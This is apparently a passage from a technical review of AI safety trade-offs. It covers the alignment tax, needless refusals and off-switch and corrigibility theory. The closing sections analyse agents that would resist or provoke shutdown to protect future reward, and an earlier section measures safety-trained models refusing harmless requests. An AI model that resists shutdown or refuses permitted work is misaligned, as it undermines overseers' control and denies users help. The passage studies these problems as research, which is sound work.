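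Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the factor of k by adding an assumption. They describe answers by d numerical features and assume that the model can set the average of each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature, takes the median weight across labellers, and trains the model on a cautious estimate of the result. A labeller who exaggerates can't drag the median far. With n comparisons per labeller, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks as √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover all the policies the model might end up with. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the loss of average utility by

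√(d/k) + c · k · √(d/n),

where c is smaller when the comparisons cover the best policy well. Both terms vanish if the number of labellers grows and the number of comparisons per labeller grows faster than its square.

The assumption about features excludes the ten-labeller example, where giving one person's favourite means withholding everyone else's. The term √(d/k) also relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the number of labellers grows. This holds when opinions are spread symmetrically but can fail when they are lopsided. If 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +10, the average weight is 3.4. The median stays close to −1 however many labellers there are, so the model minimises a feature that it should maximise.

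## A language model trained to be safe

With a KL penalty, the agent loses reward. Safety training can also make a language model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may solve fewer mathematics problems afterwards. Researchers call this drop in general capability the alignment tax, or the safety tax.

### An average over chosen tasks

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of the alignment tax to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. Researchers measure the tax with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the score before safety training minus the score afterwards, so it is an additive loss. Researchers often average the scores from several benchmarks, as in *Preference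 Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026).

A mean can hide large changes. The table shows results from Sun and colleagues, who trained Llama3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, first to imitate safe answers and then on comparisons between answers.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Additive loss | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.90 | 0.28 | 1.62 | 6.79 |
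| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.90 | 26.94 | −4.04 | 0.85 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 71.07 | 69.00 | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 67.28 | 43.25 | 24.03 | 1.56 |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless answers) | 86.61 | 84.53 | 2.08 | 1.02 |
| AdvGLUE (text altered to mislead) | 46.30 | 34.51 | 11.79 | 1.34 |
| Mean | 49.34 | 43.09 | 6.26 | 1.15 |

The mean score fell by about 6 points, but the score for following instructions fell by 24. The largest cost ratio is for SimpleQA, where the model could answer few questions to begin with. In another run, on Qwen2.5-7B, the SimpleQA score fell from 3.33 to 0.00, so the ratio has no finite value.

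The mean gives a weak bound on the worst drop within the set of benchmarks, but no bound for a task outside it. If the mean over K benchmarks falls by F, and the benchmarks that improve gain G points in total, then no benchmark can fall by more than K · F + G, which is about 42 points here.

The tax also depends on how safe the model has become, since a developer can avoid it by doing no safety training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore measures the capability lost in reaching a fixed level of safety. It lists the choice of capability tests as a blind spot of this measure.

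### Safety and capability as directions

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) proposes a theory of how large the tax has to be. At each layer, a language model turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in another makes the model more capable at some task. The trade-off then depends on the angle between the two directions.

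Let v be an arrow of length 1 in the safety direction and c an arrow of length 1 in the capability direction, with an angle α between them. Safety training moves the representation by δ. The length of δ is at most B, a budget that stands for how far the KL penalty lets the model move. The safety gain ΔS is how far δ goes in the direction v, and the change in capability ΔC is how far it goes in the direction c. For a given ΔC, the largest possible safety gain is

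ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²).

To see why, we can split δ into a part along c and a part perpendicular to c. The part along c has length ΔC and contributes ΔC · cos α to safety. The budget limits the perpendicular part to a length of at most √(B² − ΔC²). This part contributes most when it points as far towards v as it can, and its contribution is then sin α times its length.

Suppose the angle α is 120 degrees and B = 1, so cos α = −0.5 and sin α ≈ 0.87. Moving straight along v gives the full safety gain of 1 and changes capability by −0.5. If the designers allow no loss of capability, ΔC = 0 and the safety gain is 0.87, so they can avoid the whole tax by giving up 13% of the safety gain. If they accept half of the tax, ΔC = −0.25 and the safety gain is 0.96.

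| Angle | Change in capability at the full safety gain | Largest safety gain with no loss of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | +0.5 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 150° | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

By the equation, safety and capability rise together at an angle of 0 and begin to conflict only above 90 degrees, yet Young describes 0 as the hardest case. The confusion may come from Young's summary measure, the tax rate τ, which measures how much safety the designers lose by holding capability exactly fixed, whether it would otherwise have risen or fallen. For one capability, τ equals cos² α, which is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees.

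With several capabilities, τ is the squared length of the part of v that lies in the space spanned by all the capability directions. Holding every capability fixed leaves a safety gain of B√(1 − τ). Suppose the capability directions are at right angles to one another, and each is at 120 degrees to the safety direction. Each capability held fixed then adds 0.25 to τ. Holding one fixed reduces the safety gain by only 13%, but holding two fixed reduces it to 0.71B, and holding four fixed reduces it to zero.

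Young also predicts that part of the tax shrinks as the model gets larger. Some capabilities overlap with safety only because the model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. If their directions are random, m such capabilities add about m/d to τ in d dimensions. For 100 capabilities, that is 2.4% when d = 4,096 and 0.6% when d = 16,384. Other overlaps would remain at any size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation.

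The equation limits the loss of capability to B, which is a distance in the model's internal space. To convert this distance to points on a test, we multiply it by how steeply the test score changes along c. If the score changes by 10 points per unit of distance, a ΔC of −0.5 lowers the score by 5 points, and if it changes by 100 points per unit, the same ΔC lowers it by 50. The theory puts no limit on this steepness, so we can't bound the loss of utility without measuring the steepness.

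### How well the assumptions hold

The theory is simplest if safety is a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for refusals. It compared the representations of prompts that a model should refuse with those of harmless prompts, separately for 11 sets of prompts covering reasons to refuse such as safety, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. The resulting directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart, so refusal isn't a single direction.

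Yet pushing the model along any of these directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Treating refusal as one direction may therefore be a reasonable approximation for predicting how often a model refuses, but it is a poorer one for predicting what happens when a direction is removed. After they removed the safety direction, the model still refused 30% to 50% of the prompts in the sets unrelated to safety.

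Other assumptions have less support. The equation holds only near the starting point, because the directions may turn as training continues. It also covers only the average shift over all inputs and, as Young notes, not worst-case inputs. Young shows that several published results fit the theory, but acknowledges that they would fit any model that ranges smoothly from full conflict to independence. A stronger test would measure the angles before training and check whether they predict the losses.

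### Losses in reasoning models

Some of the largest measured losses are for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe answers. In the DirectRefusal dataset, each example had a short, fixed chain of thought followed by a refusal. In the SafeChain dataset, the chains of thought were long. The harmful score is the percentage of harmful test questions that the model answered harmfully.

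| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Mean | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then did worse on all three tests than it had before it was trained to reason. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the cost ratio was 3. SafeChain reduced capability much less, but it also improved safety much less. On another reasoning model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score from 49.49 to 41.41, while the harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5.

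These ratios depend on which score is treated as zero. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The ratio for DirectRefusal on GPQA is 58.59/35.35, or 1.66, using the raw scores. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing raises it to 33.59/10.35, or 3.25.

The training in this study was simple and did nothing to preserve the model's reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety examples closer to a model's own way of reasoning may do less damage. SafeChain's long examples came from a larger model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. Training a smaller model from that family on them lowered its GPQA score by only 1 point, but its harmful score also fell less, from 50.7 to 42.1. Another approach, in *SAVeR²* (2026), first trains the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that pass automatic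 checks.

### Training that protects chosen capabilities

Some newer methods lose far less. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, restrict each training step so that it does not affect a sample of ordinary tasks. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. Let K be a matrix that lists the layer's inputs on the sample. If training changes the weights by Δ, and ΔK = 0, then

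(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK,

so the layer's output on the sample stays the same. The method, NSPO, removes the part of each step that would break this condition. In practice it holds only approximately, because the method leaves training free to use directions in which the inputs vary very little.

The sample had 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

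| Safety training | MATH score | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.80 | 13.83% |
| SafeRLHF | 44.63 | 32.25% |
| W-DOOR | 37.15 | 0.51% |
| BFPO | 74.55 | 11.33% |
| NSPO | 75.05 | 0.50% |

Across seven capability benchmarks and two models, most of NSPO's losses were under 1 point. The largest was on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, where Llama3-8B's score fell from 96.15 to 93.23. When Niu and colleagues used an ordinary KL penalty instead of the restriction, the models kept their capabilities but were much less safe.

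Sun and colleagues use a similar method, which estimates which changes to the weights would make the model worse on a few small reference datasets and removes those changes from each safety update. With this protection, the IFEval score of the Llama model in the first table fell from 67.28 to 57.67, compared with 43.25 without it. The score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 64.33 to 63.96, compared with 51.94 without it. However, the Qwen model's MMLU score fell further with the protection, from 73.50 to 70.64, than without it, to 72.14.

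Small losses on these benchmarks are weak evidence about the worst case, because the protection covers only the sampled tasks. Suppose a layer computes 2a + 3b from inputs a and b, and b is always 0 in the sample. Training can change the 3 to 1,003 without affecting any output on the sample. On a task where b = 1, the output changes by 1,000. The condition ΔK = 0 therefore gives no bound on the loss for tasks that use inputs outside the sample.

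Sun and colleagues' experiments show a mild version of this. Ordinary training on comparisons lowered the SimpleQA score of Qwen2.5-7B from 3.33 to 1.57. Protecting only helpfulness gave a score of 1.94. Protecting only truthfulness gave 3.17, but the model followed instructions less well than with no protection. Protecting both gave 3.35 and restored most of the instruction following. Their guarantee is only a first-order approximation, so errors can build up over many steps. When the method never updated its estimate of which changes to avoid, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.50.

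A designer could protect a larger sample, but this leaves less room for safety, as in the example with four capabilities. Niu and colleagues found that increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples preserved capability better but made the model less safe.

Benchmarks can also miss a loss on the tasks they do cover. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the best models well. Small differences in score on such a benchmark are weak evidence about capability.

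### Overconfidence and merging

Most studies of the alignment tax measure accuracy, but training can also make a model overconfident. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gap grew from 0.024 before training to 0.533 afterwards. A model that was right 40% of the time but 93% confident would have a gap of 0.53. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 42.4% to 39.8%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the damage.

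The study doesn't show how much of the overconfidence comes from safety training, because the original model also received all the other training that turned it into an assistant.

Hu and colleagues repaired part of the damage by merging, or averaging the weights of the models before and after training. Merging had already done well in a 2024 study of losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). In the table, a higher score on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, means a safer model.

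| Weight on the trained model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration gap | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

The half-and-half model is more accurate than either of the models it combines and has half the calibration gap of the trained one. But it is no safer than the original model, and it follows instructions much less well. Even a weight of 0.9 loses about two-thirds of the safety gain on ToxiGen and recovers only a fifth of the lost calibration. Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk, because the original model is already public and no merged model is less safe than it. In their results for Qwen2.5-7B, though, every merged model scored slightly lower on ToxiGen (57.8 to 59.3) than the original (60.3).

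In Young's theory, merging is a poor way to reduce the tax. With an angle of 120 degrees, going half as far along v gives a safety gain of 0.5 and a capability loss of 0.25, whereas the best change with the same loss gives a safety gain of 0.96. The theory treats capability as changing in a straight line, so a model halfway between two others should score halfway between them. It therefore cannot explain why the half-and-half model beat both originals on MMLU-Pro.

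### Needless refusals

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Capability benchmarks contain few such requests, so these refusals barely affect their scores. If a model refuses one harmless request in 1,000, its average score falls by at most 0.1 points out of 100. But the model's utility to the person who made that request may fall to zero, and the cost ratio then has no finite value.

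Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this loss on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in six languages. They compared four open models' answers before and after largely removing the models' tendency to refuse, and had another language model judge which answer was more helpful. The loss is the share of comparisons that the modified model won. When the judge and human annotators both picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time.

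Refusals accounted for most of the lost utility on the requests closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe. On the other two sets of requests, the safe models refused only slightly more often, but their answers were still less helpful. They tended to give fewer practical steps and cover less of the subject, which a count of refusals would not measure.

The loss of utility also varied by language. For most of the models it was larger in other languages than in English, and in many cases the safeguards were weaker in those languages too. An average over all users would hide these differences. For Qwen3-32B, however, the loss was larger in English (57.4%) than in Thai (45.0%). Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower figure to safeguards that often failed to engage outside English, which also left those users more exposed to harmful answers.

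## An agent that lets a human stop it

The modifications described so far determine in advance how the agent will behave. A designer can instead build an agent that proposes an action and waits for a human to allow it or switch the agent off. The utility lost depends mostly on how well the human decides and what the human knows.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent with one possible action, which is worth U to a human. U is negative if the action is harmful. The human knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution for it. The agent can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off. The human and the agent both want the result to be as high as possible.

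A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of U and 0. Therefore

average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0).

The right side is the most utility the agent can expect without the human's help, so the agent loses no expected utility by waiting. If U might be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because the human's decision gives the agent information it lacks.

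Suppose a delivery program can take a new route that would deliver 10 extra parcels with probability 0.7 and lose 20 with probability 0.3. Taking the route at once gains 7 − 6 = 1 parcel on average. If the program waits for a dispatcher who knows which case it is, it gains 7 on average.

The proof assumes that the agent and the human share a goal. If the program counts only parcels and the dispatcher also cares about near-misses, the dispatcher may stop every useful plan. The loss in parcels can then be as large as under a ban.

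### A human who makes mistakes

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Compared with acting at once, waiting loses an average of

(1 − π(U)) · U.

This counts the good actions that the human blocks and subtracts the harm from the bad actions that the human stops.

Suppose that for every value of U the human errs with probability at most ε, where ε is no more than 1/2. The human allows a good action at least 1 − ε of the time, so for positive U, π(U) · U ≥ (1 − ε) · U. The human allows a bad action at most ε of the time, so for negative U, π(U) · U ≥ ε · U ≥ (1 − ε) · U. Waiting therefore yields at least 1 − ε times the average of U. If that average is positive,

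cost ratio ≤ 1/(1 − ε).

With an error rate of 5%, the ratio is at most about 1.05. The ratio reaches this bound when every action is good and the human blocks a fixed share ε of them regardless of their value. If some actions are bad, the agent may still gain by waiting. In the route example, waiting for a dispatcher who errs 10% of the time yields 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 6 = 5.7 parcels, compared with 1 for taking the route at once.

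Even if a human rarely makes mistakes, an agent can lose an unbounded share of its utility by letting the human stop it. Suppose an action is worth 1 with probability 0.99 and 1,000 with probability 0.01, and the human blocks it only when it is worth 1,000, perhaps because it looks too good to be true. The human errs only 1% of the time. But acting at once yields 0.99 + 10 = 10.99 on average, and waiting yields 0.99, so the ratio of the two is about 11. If the human instead blocked a random 1% of actions, the ratio would be about 1.01. If the rare action is worth M instead of 1,000, the ratio is 1 + M/99, which grows without bound as M increases.

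The additive loss is easier to bound. If no action is worth more than M, the loss is at most M times the average error rate. Here that bound is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which is exactly what the agent loses.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model,

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how noisy the human's decisions are. This human is right at least half the time for every U, so the cost ratio is at most 2. The additive loss is at most about 0.28β, because U/(1 + e^(U/β)) never exceeds that. With β = 10 parcels, waiting loses at most 2.8 parcels, however large the stakes. The example with a ratio of 11 falls outside the model because the human there makes the most mistakes on the most valuable actions.

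An agent that already knows U gains nothing by waiting and loses utility whenever the human makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the child switch it off. The less certain the agent is about U, the more it gains by waiting.

A designer might therefore make an agent less certain than its evidence warrants, so that it waits more readily. In the paper's simulations, though, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, because a very uncertain agent can't tell which action is worth proposing.

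These bounds also ignore the value of the human's attention. If each question takes up attention worth c, asking can reduce the agent's utility by a further c. An agent that asks before each action would then produce no net utility if each action is worth c.

### When the agent knows something the human does not

The human in the off-switch game knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that requiring the agent to wait for the human's decision can reduce utility even if the human is perfectly rational.

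In the paper's main example, a user asks a program to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the program knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the utility of running the code. Not running it has utility 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
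| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the program always waits, the user learns nothing about the code. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the user agrees. The overall average is 1.

The program can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting only for modern code. Legacy code is worth +1 on average. With modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, so compulsory waiting has a cost ratio of 1.75. Compulsory waiting is still better than never waiting, which would average only 0.5.

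The ratio has no bound in general. Suppose an action is worth +1 or −0.98, each with probability 1/2, and the program knows which but the human can't tell. A free program acts only when the action is good, for an average of 0.5. If the program must propose the action in either case and wait, the human can only always allow it or always refuse it, and always allowing it yields 0.01 on average. The ratio is then 0.5/0.01 = 50, and it grows without limit as the bad action's value approaches −1.

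Garber and colleagues identify two conditions under which an agent loses no utility by always waiting. Either the agent has no useful information that the human lacks, or it can tell the human everything it has observed before the human decides. In the file example, one truthful message about the type of code would be enough to raise the average to 2.

Partial improvements are less predictable. In a second example, the version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

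| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version, the best policy is for the program to always wait, which yields 1 on average. If the user sees the full version number, the best policy is to run type A at once and wait with type B, which yields 4/3, while always waiting would yield 7/6. Better information for the user therefore raises the average payoff from compulsory waiting from 1 to 7/6, but it also raises the ratio of the best policy's payoff to that payoff from 1 to 8/7, or about 1.14.

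### When the agent's goal is close to the human's

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and lets the agent's goal differ from the human's. The trained agent stays unchanged, and an added layer decides at each step whether to act on the agent's proposal or ask the human. At the same moment, the human decides whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action only if the layer asks and the human has chosen to oversee.

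Suppose the layer's score and the human's score for any pair of policies differ by at most δ. Overman and Bayati prove that if the layer gains more than 2δ by acting instead of asking, the human gains too. The human's score for acting is at most δ below the layer's, and the human's score for asking is at most δ above it, so the human's gain is at most 2δ smaller than the layer's. With δ = 3 parcels, if the layer gains 8 by acting, the human gains at least 2, and would lose at least 2 parcels under a rule that forced the layer to ask. The same argument shows that when the layer gains any amount by acting instead of asking, the human loses at most 2δ.

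This result says when it is safe not to ask. Another of their theorems limits what oversight costs the original task. Suppose that whenever the human replaces an action, the replacement is at most ε worse than letting the original policy continue, counting all later effects. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the total loss is at most

ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.1 parcels and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 10 parcels. For comparison, delivering one parcel at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

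Overman and Bayati point out that the condition usually fails if the human can only switch the agent off. For example, stopping an agent that would have delivered a parcel at every step loses all 100 deliveries. The bound therefore requires a good alternative to the proposed action, just as the bound for a ban requires a good permitted plan.

In a grid-world test, the original policy took an efficient path through lava, and the simulated human could only substitute random safe moves. After training, the two players reached the goal without touching lava, and each intervened in about 28% of steps. Random safe moves can lead well away from the goal, so ε may be large here.

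### Agents that ask for help

An agent may also ask what to do, rather than whether to go ahead. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces T situations in turn and can ask a mentor about any of them. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's score is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in all T situations. Its regret is the mentor's score minus its own. An agent that asked every time would have no regret but would never become independent, so the number of questions must grow more slowly than T.

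The analysis assumes that advice carries over to similar situations, so if the agent uses advice from a situation at distance x, its chance of catastrophe rises by at most L · x. This assumption is not enough in general, because any agent that asks the mentor so rarely has a worst-case regret that approaches 1 as T grows, even if the mentor is never wrong.

To see why, suppose the situations are points between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the line is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent choose in other sections. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section, where it causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 20,000. An agent that faces a million random situations and asks only a few hundred questions has to guess in nearly every section. It is wrong about half the time, and its chance of avoiding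 catastrophe throughout is about 4 in a million.

The guarantee is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm in Plaut, Zhu and Russell mostly follows what it has learned, but asks the mentor when the situation is too far from any in which the mentor has recommended the action it would otherwise take. Regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks then both go to zero as T grows.

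An agent can avoid every danger and still achieve nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures regret by total reward, in environments where some actions have permanent effects. In one example, an agent without help can only guess between two unlabelled actions, one of which leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. With a mentor, and under assumptions similar to those of the 2024 paper, the agent's total regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than T.

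The rates depend heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table shows the rates for a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| | 1 number | 10 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of catastrophe (2024) | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Questions (2024) | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Average reward lost per round, out of 1 (2025) | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Questions (2025) | 32,000 | 530,000 |

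When a situation is described by ten numbers, the agent asks for help in more than half of all rounds, and the guarantee is still weak. Real situations usually need far more numbers. The 2025 paper calls its rates barely sublinear in such cases and suggests giving the agent a set of examples to start with. Both algorithms also need a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains an open problem.

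These bounds limit the loss relative to the mentor, not relative to the best policy. If the mentor earns 0.1 per round and the best policy earns 1, an agent that matches the mentor has a cost ratio of 10.

An agent without a mentor available can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* studies an agent that earns 0 if it abstains and at most 1 if it acts, but can lose any amount by acting in an unfamiliar situation. A cautious algorithm can make its average regret approach zero if situations are drawn from one fixed distribution, but no algorithm can do so if every situation is very unfamiliar. For example, suppose that acting either earns 1 in every one of 1,000 rounds or loses 999 in every round. An agent that acts even once risks losing 999, and one that never acts may miss out on 1,000.

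### Putting obedience strictly first

All these agents wait or ask because they expect it to pay. A designer can also reward obedience directly and make that reward outweigh everything else. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this with five separate scores. ("Corrigible" describes an agent that accepts correction and shutdown.) In order of priority, they reward:

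1. waiting for the human's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible side effects, with a version of attainable utility preservation
5. doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores. If the task score always lies between −B and B, Nayebi gives conditions on the weights under which no gain on the task can make up for a failure on the scores above it. In the simplest case, with B = 100 parcels, the weights 404, 300, 202, 201 and 1 meet these conditions. On the score with weight 404, waiting earns +1 and acting without permission earns −1, so an agent that acts without permission loses 2 × 404 = 808 points compared with waiting. The task score can change the sum by at most 200 points.

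Nayebi proves that in a single round, such an agent's best policy is always to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects. Unlike the agents in Garber and colleagues' examples, it waits regardless of what the human knows or how often the human errs. It can also send messages, so in the file example it could tell the user which type of code it had written and then wait without losing utility.

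To be this reliable, the agent must be willing to give up any amount of task reward. The earlier bound for a penalty still applies, but it only limits the loss from avoiding one unauthorised action to 808 parcels, which is more than the agent could ever lose. If the task were worth a million parcels instead of 100, the conditions would require larger weights, and the agent would still wait. When the human then refuses by mistake, the agent gets nothing and the cost ratio has no finite value.

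Nayebi guarantees that the expected task utility is at least zero if the human always stops the agent when stopping looks better than acting, and if being switched off is not harmful on average. A human who stops every action, good or bad, meets the first condition. This floor is zero no matter how much utility the task could have yielded. Without these conditions there is no floor, because an obedient agent with a careless overseer can do harm.

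In practice the agent would have to learn the five scores, and its estimates would contain errors. Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation in one round is at most a constant times the total error. The constant shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen, and it is 5/3 for the weights above. To guarantee a violation probability below 10%, even a perfect planner would need to estimate the weighted sum to within 0.015 points, although the sum can vary by more than 1,000 points.

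The corresponding theorem for agents that act over many rounds covers only very impatient ones. It requires every gap between priorities, as Nayebi measures them, to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the four safety weights plus B times the task weight, and γ is how much the next round counts relative to this one. The smallest gap is always less than the fourth weight, and therefore less than S/4, so γ must be below 1/9. The agent must therefore value a parcel in the next round at less than a ninth of a parcel now.

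### Patience and the shutdown button

Patience makes shutdown harder to arrange for ordinary agents too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. The first shows that, under some basic consistency conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get people to press it.

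The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent looks for facts and can find 0 to 5 of them, either in a short run before shutdown or in a long run. This gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts among runs of the same length, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to influence the button.

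The third theorem concerns what the agent will sacrifice to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather find no facts today and 101 tomorrow than 50 today and none tomorrow. Suppose it is also indifferent between finding none tomorrow and being shut down tomorrow. It must then prefer no facts today and 101 tomorrow to 50 today followed by shutdown, so it will give up 50 facts today to keep the button unpressed.

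Thornley's general result does not assume this indifference. It assumes that the agent can compare any two options, that its preferences are transitive and do not depend on what else is available, and that it cares only about when shutdown happens and how much utility it gets at each step. If such an agent is patient enough to sacrifice utility now for more later, then in at least one case it will make the same sacrifice to prevent or cause shutdown. The more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice for a given later gain.

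Suppose an agent finds one fact per step forever and values each step at γ times the one before, where γ is its discount factor. Its future after today is then worth γ/(1 − γ) facts today, which is 1 fact for γ = 0.5, 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. The agent would give up at most this much to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, so a penalty for interfering with the button has to exceed this amount to work. The penalty needed therefore grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

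Making the agent less patient would reduce how much it is willing to give up, but can also greatly reduce the total number of facts it gets. With γ = 0.5, an agent prefers 1 fact now to 1,000 facts ten steps later, because 1,000 × 0.5^10 is about 0.98. The ratio between the two totals is 1,000, and longer delays allow larger ratios.

### The cost of indifference

Designers could instead make the agent indifferent to the button. In one proposal, if somebody presses the button, the agent receives a bonus that raises its expected score to what it would have been if nobody had. The agent that finds one fact per step needs a bonus of 1 when γ = 0.5 and 99 when γ = 0.99, so more patient agents need larger bonuses.

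The bonus added to the agent's score reduces the number of facts only by changing the agent's choices. Since the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, it chooses as if nobody will. Suppose one plan finds 101 facts but saves them only at the end, and another finds 100 and saves them as it goes. The indifferent agent picks the first plan. If there is a 99% chance of shutdown before the end, that plan yields 1.01 facts on average, while the second yields 100, a ratio of about 99. The ratio grows without limit as the chance of shutdown approaches 100%.

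*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes a bet that exposes the same flaw. The agent gains one paperclip if nobody presses the button and loses a million if somebody does. An agent with this kind of bonus accepts the bet no matter how likely somebody is to press the button, so the additive loss is also unbounded.

A better-designed bonus can't fully solve the problem. The proof uses the example of a war between Northland and Southland, in which the agent should not care who wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier urges the king he visits to surrender, which means the king's country will probably lose. He also charges a small fee for carrying a bet against that country.

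| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

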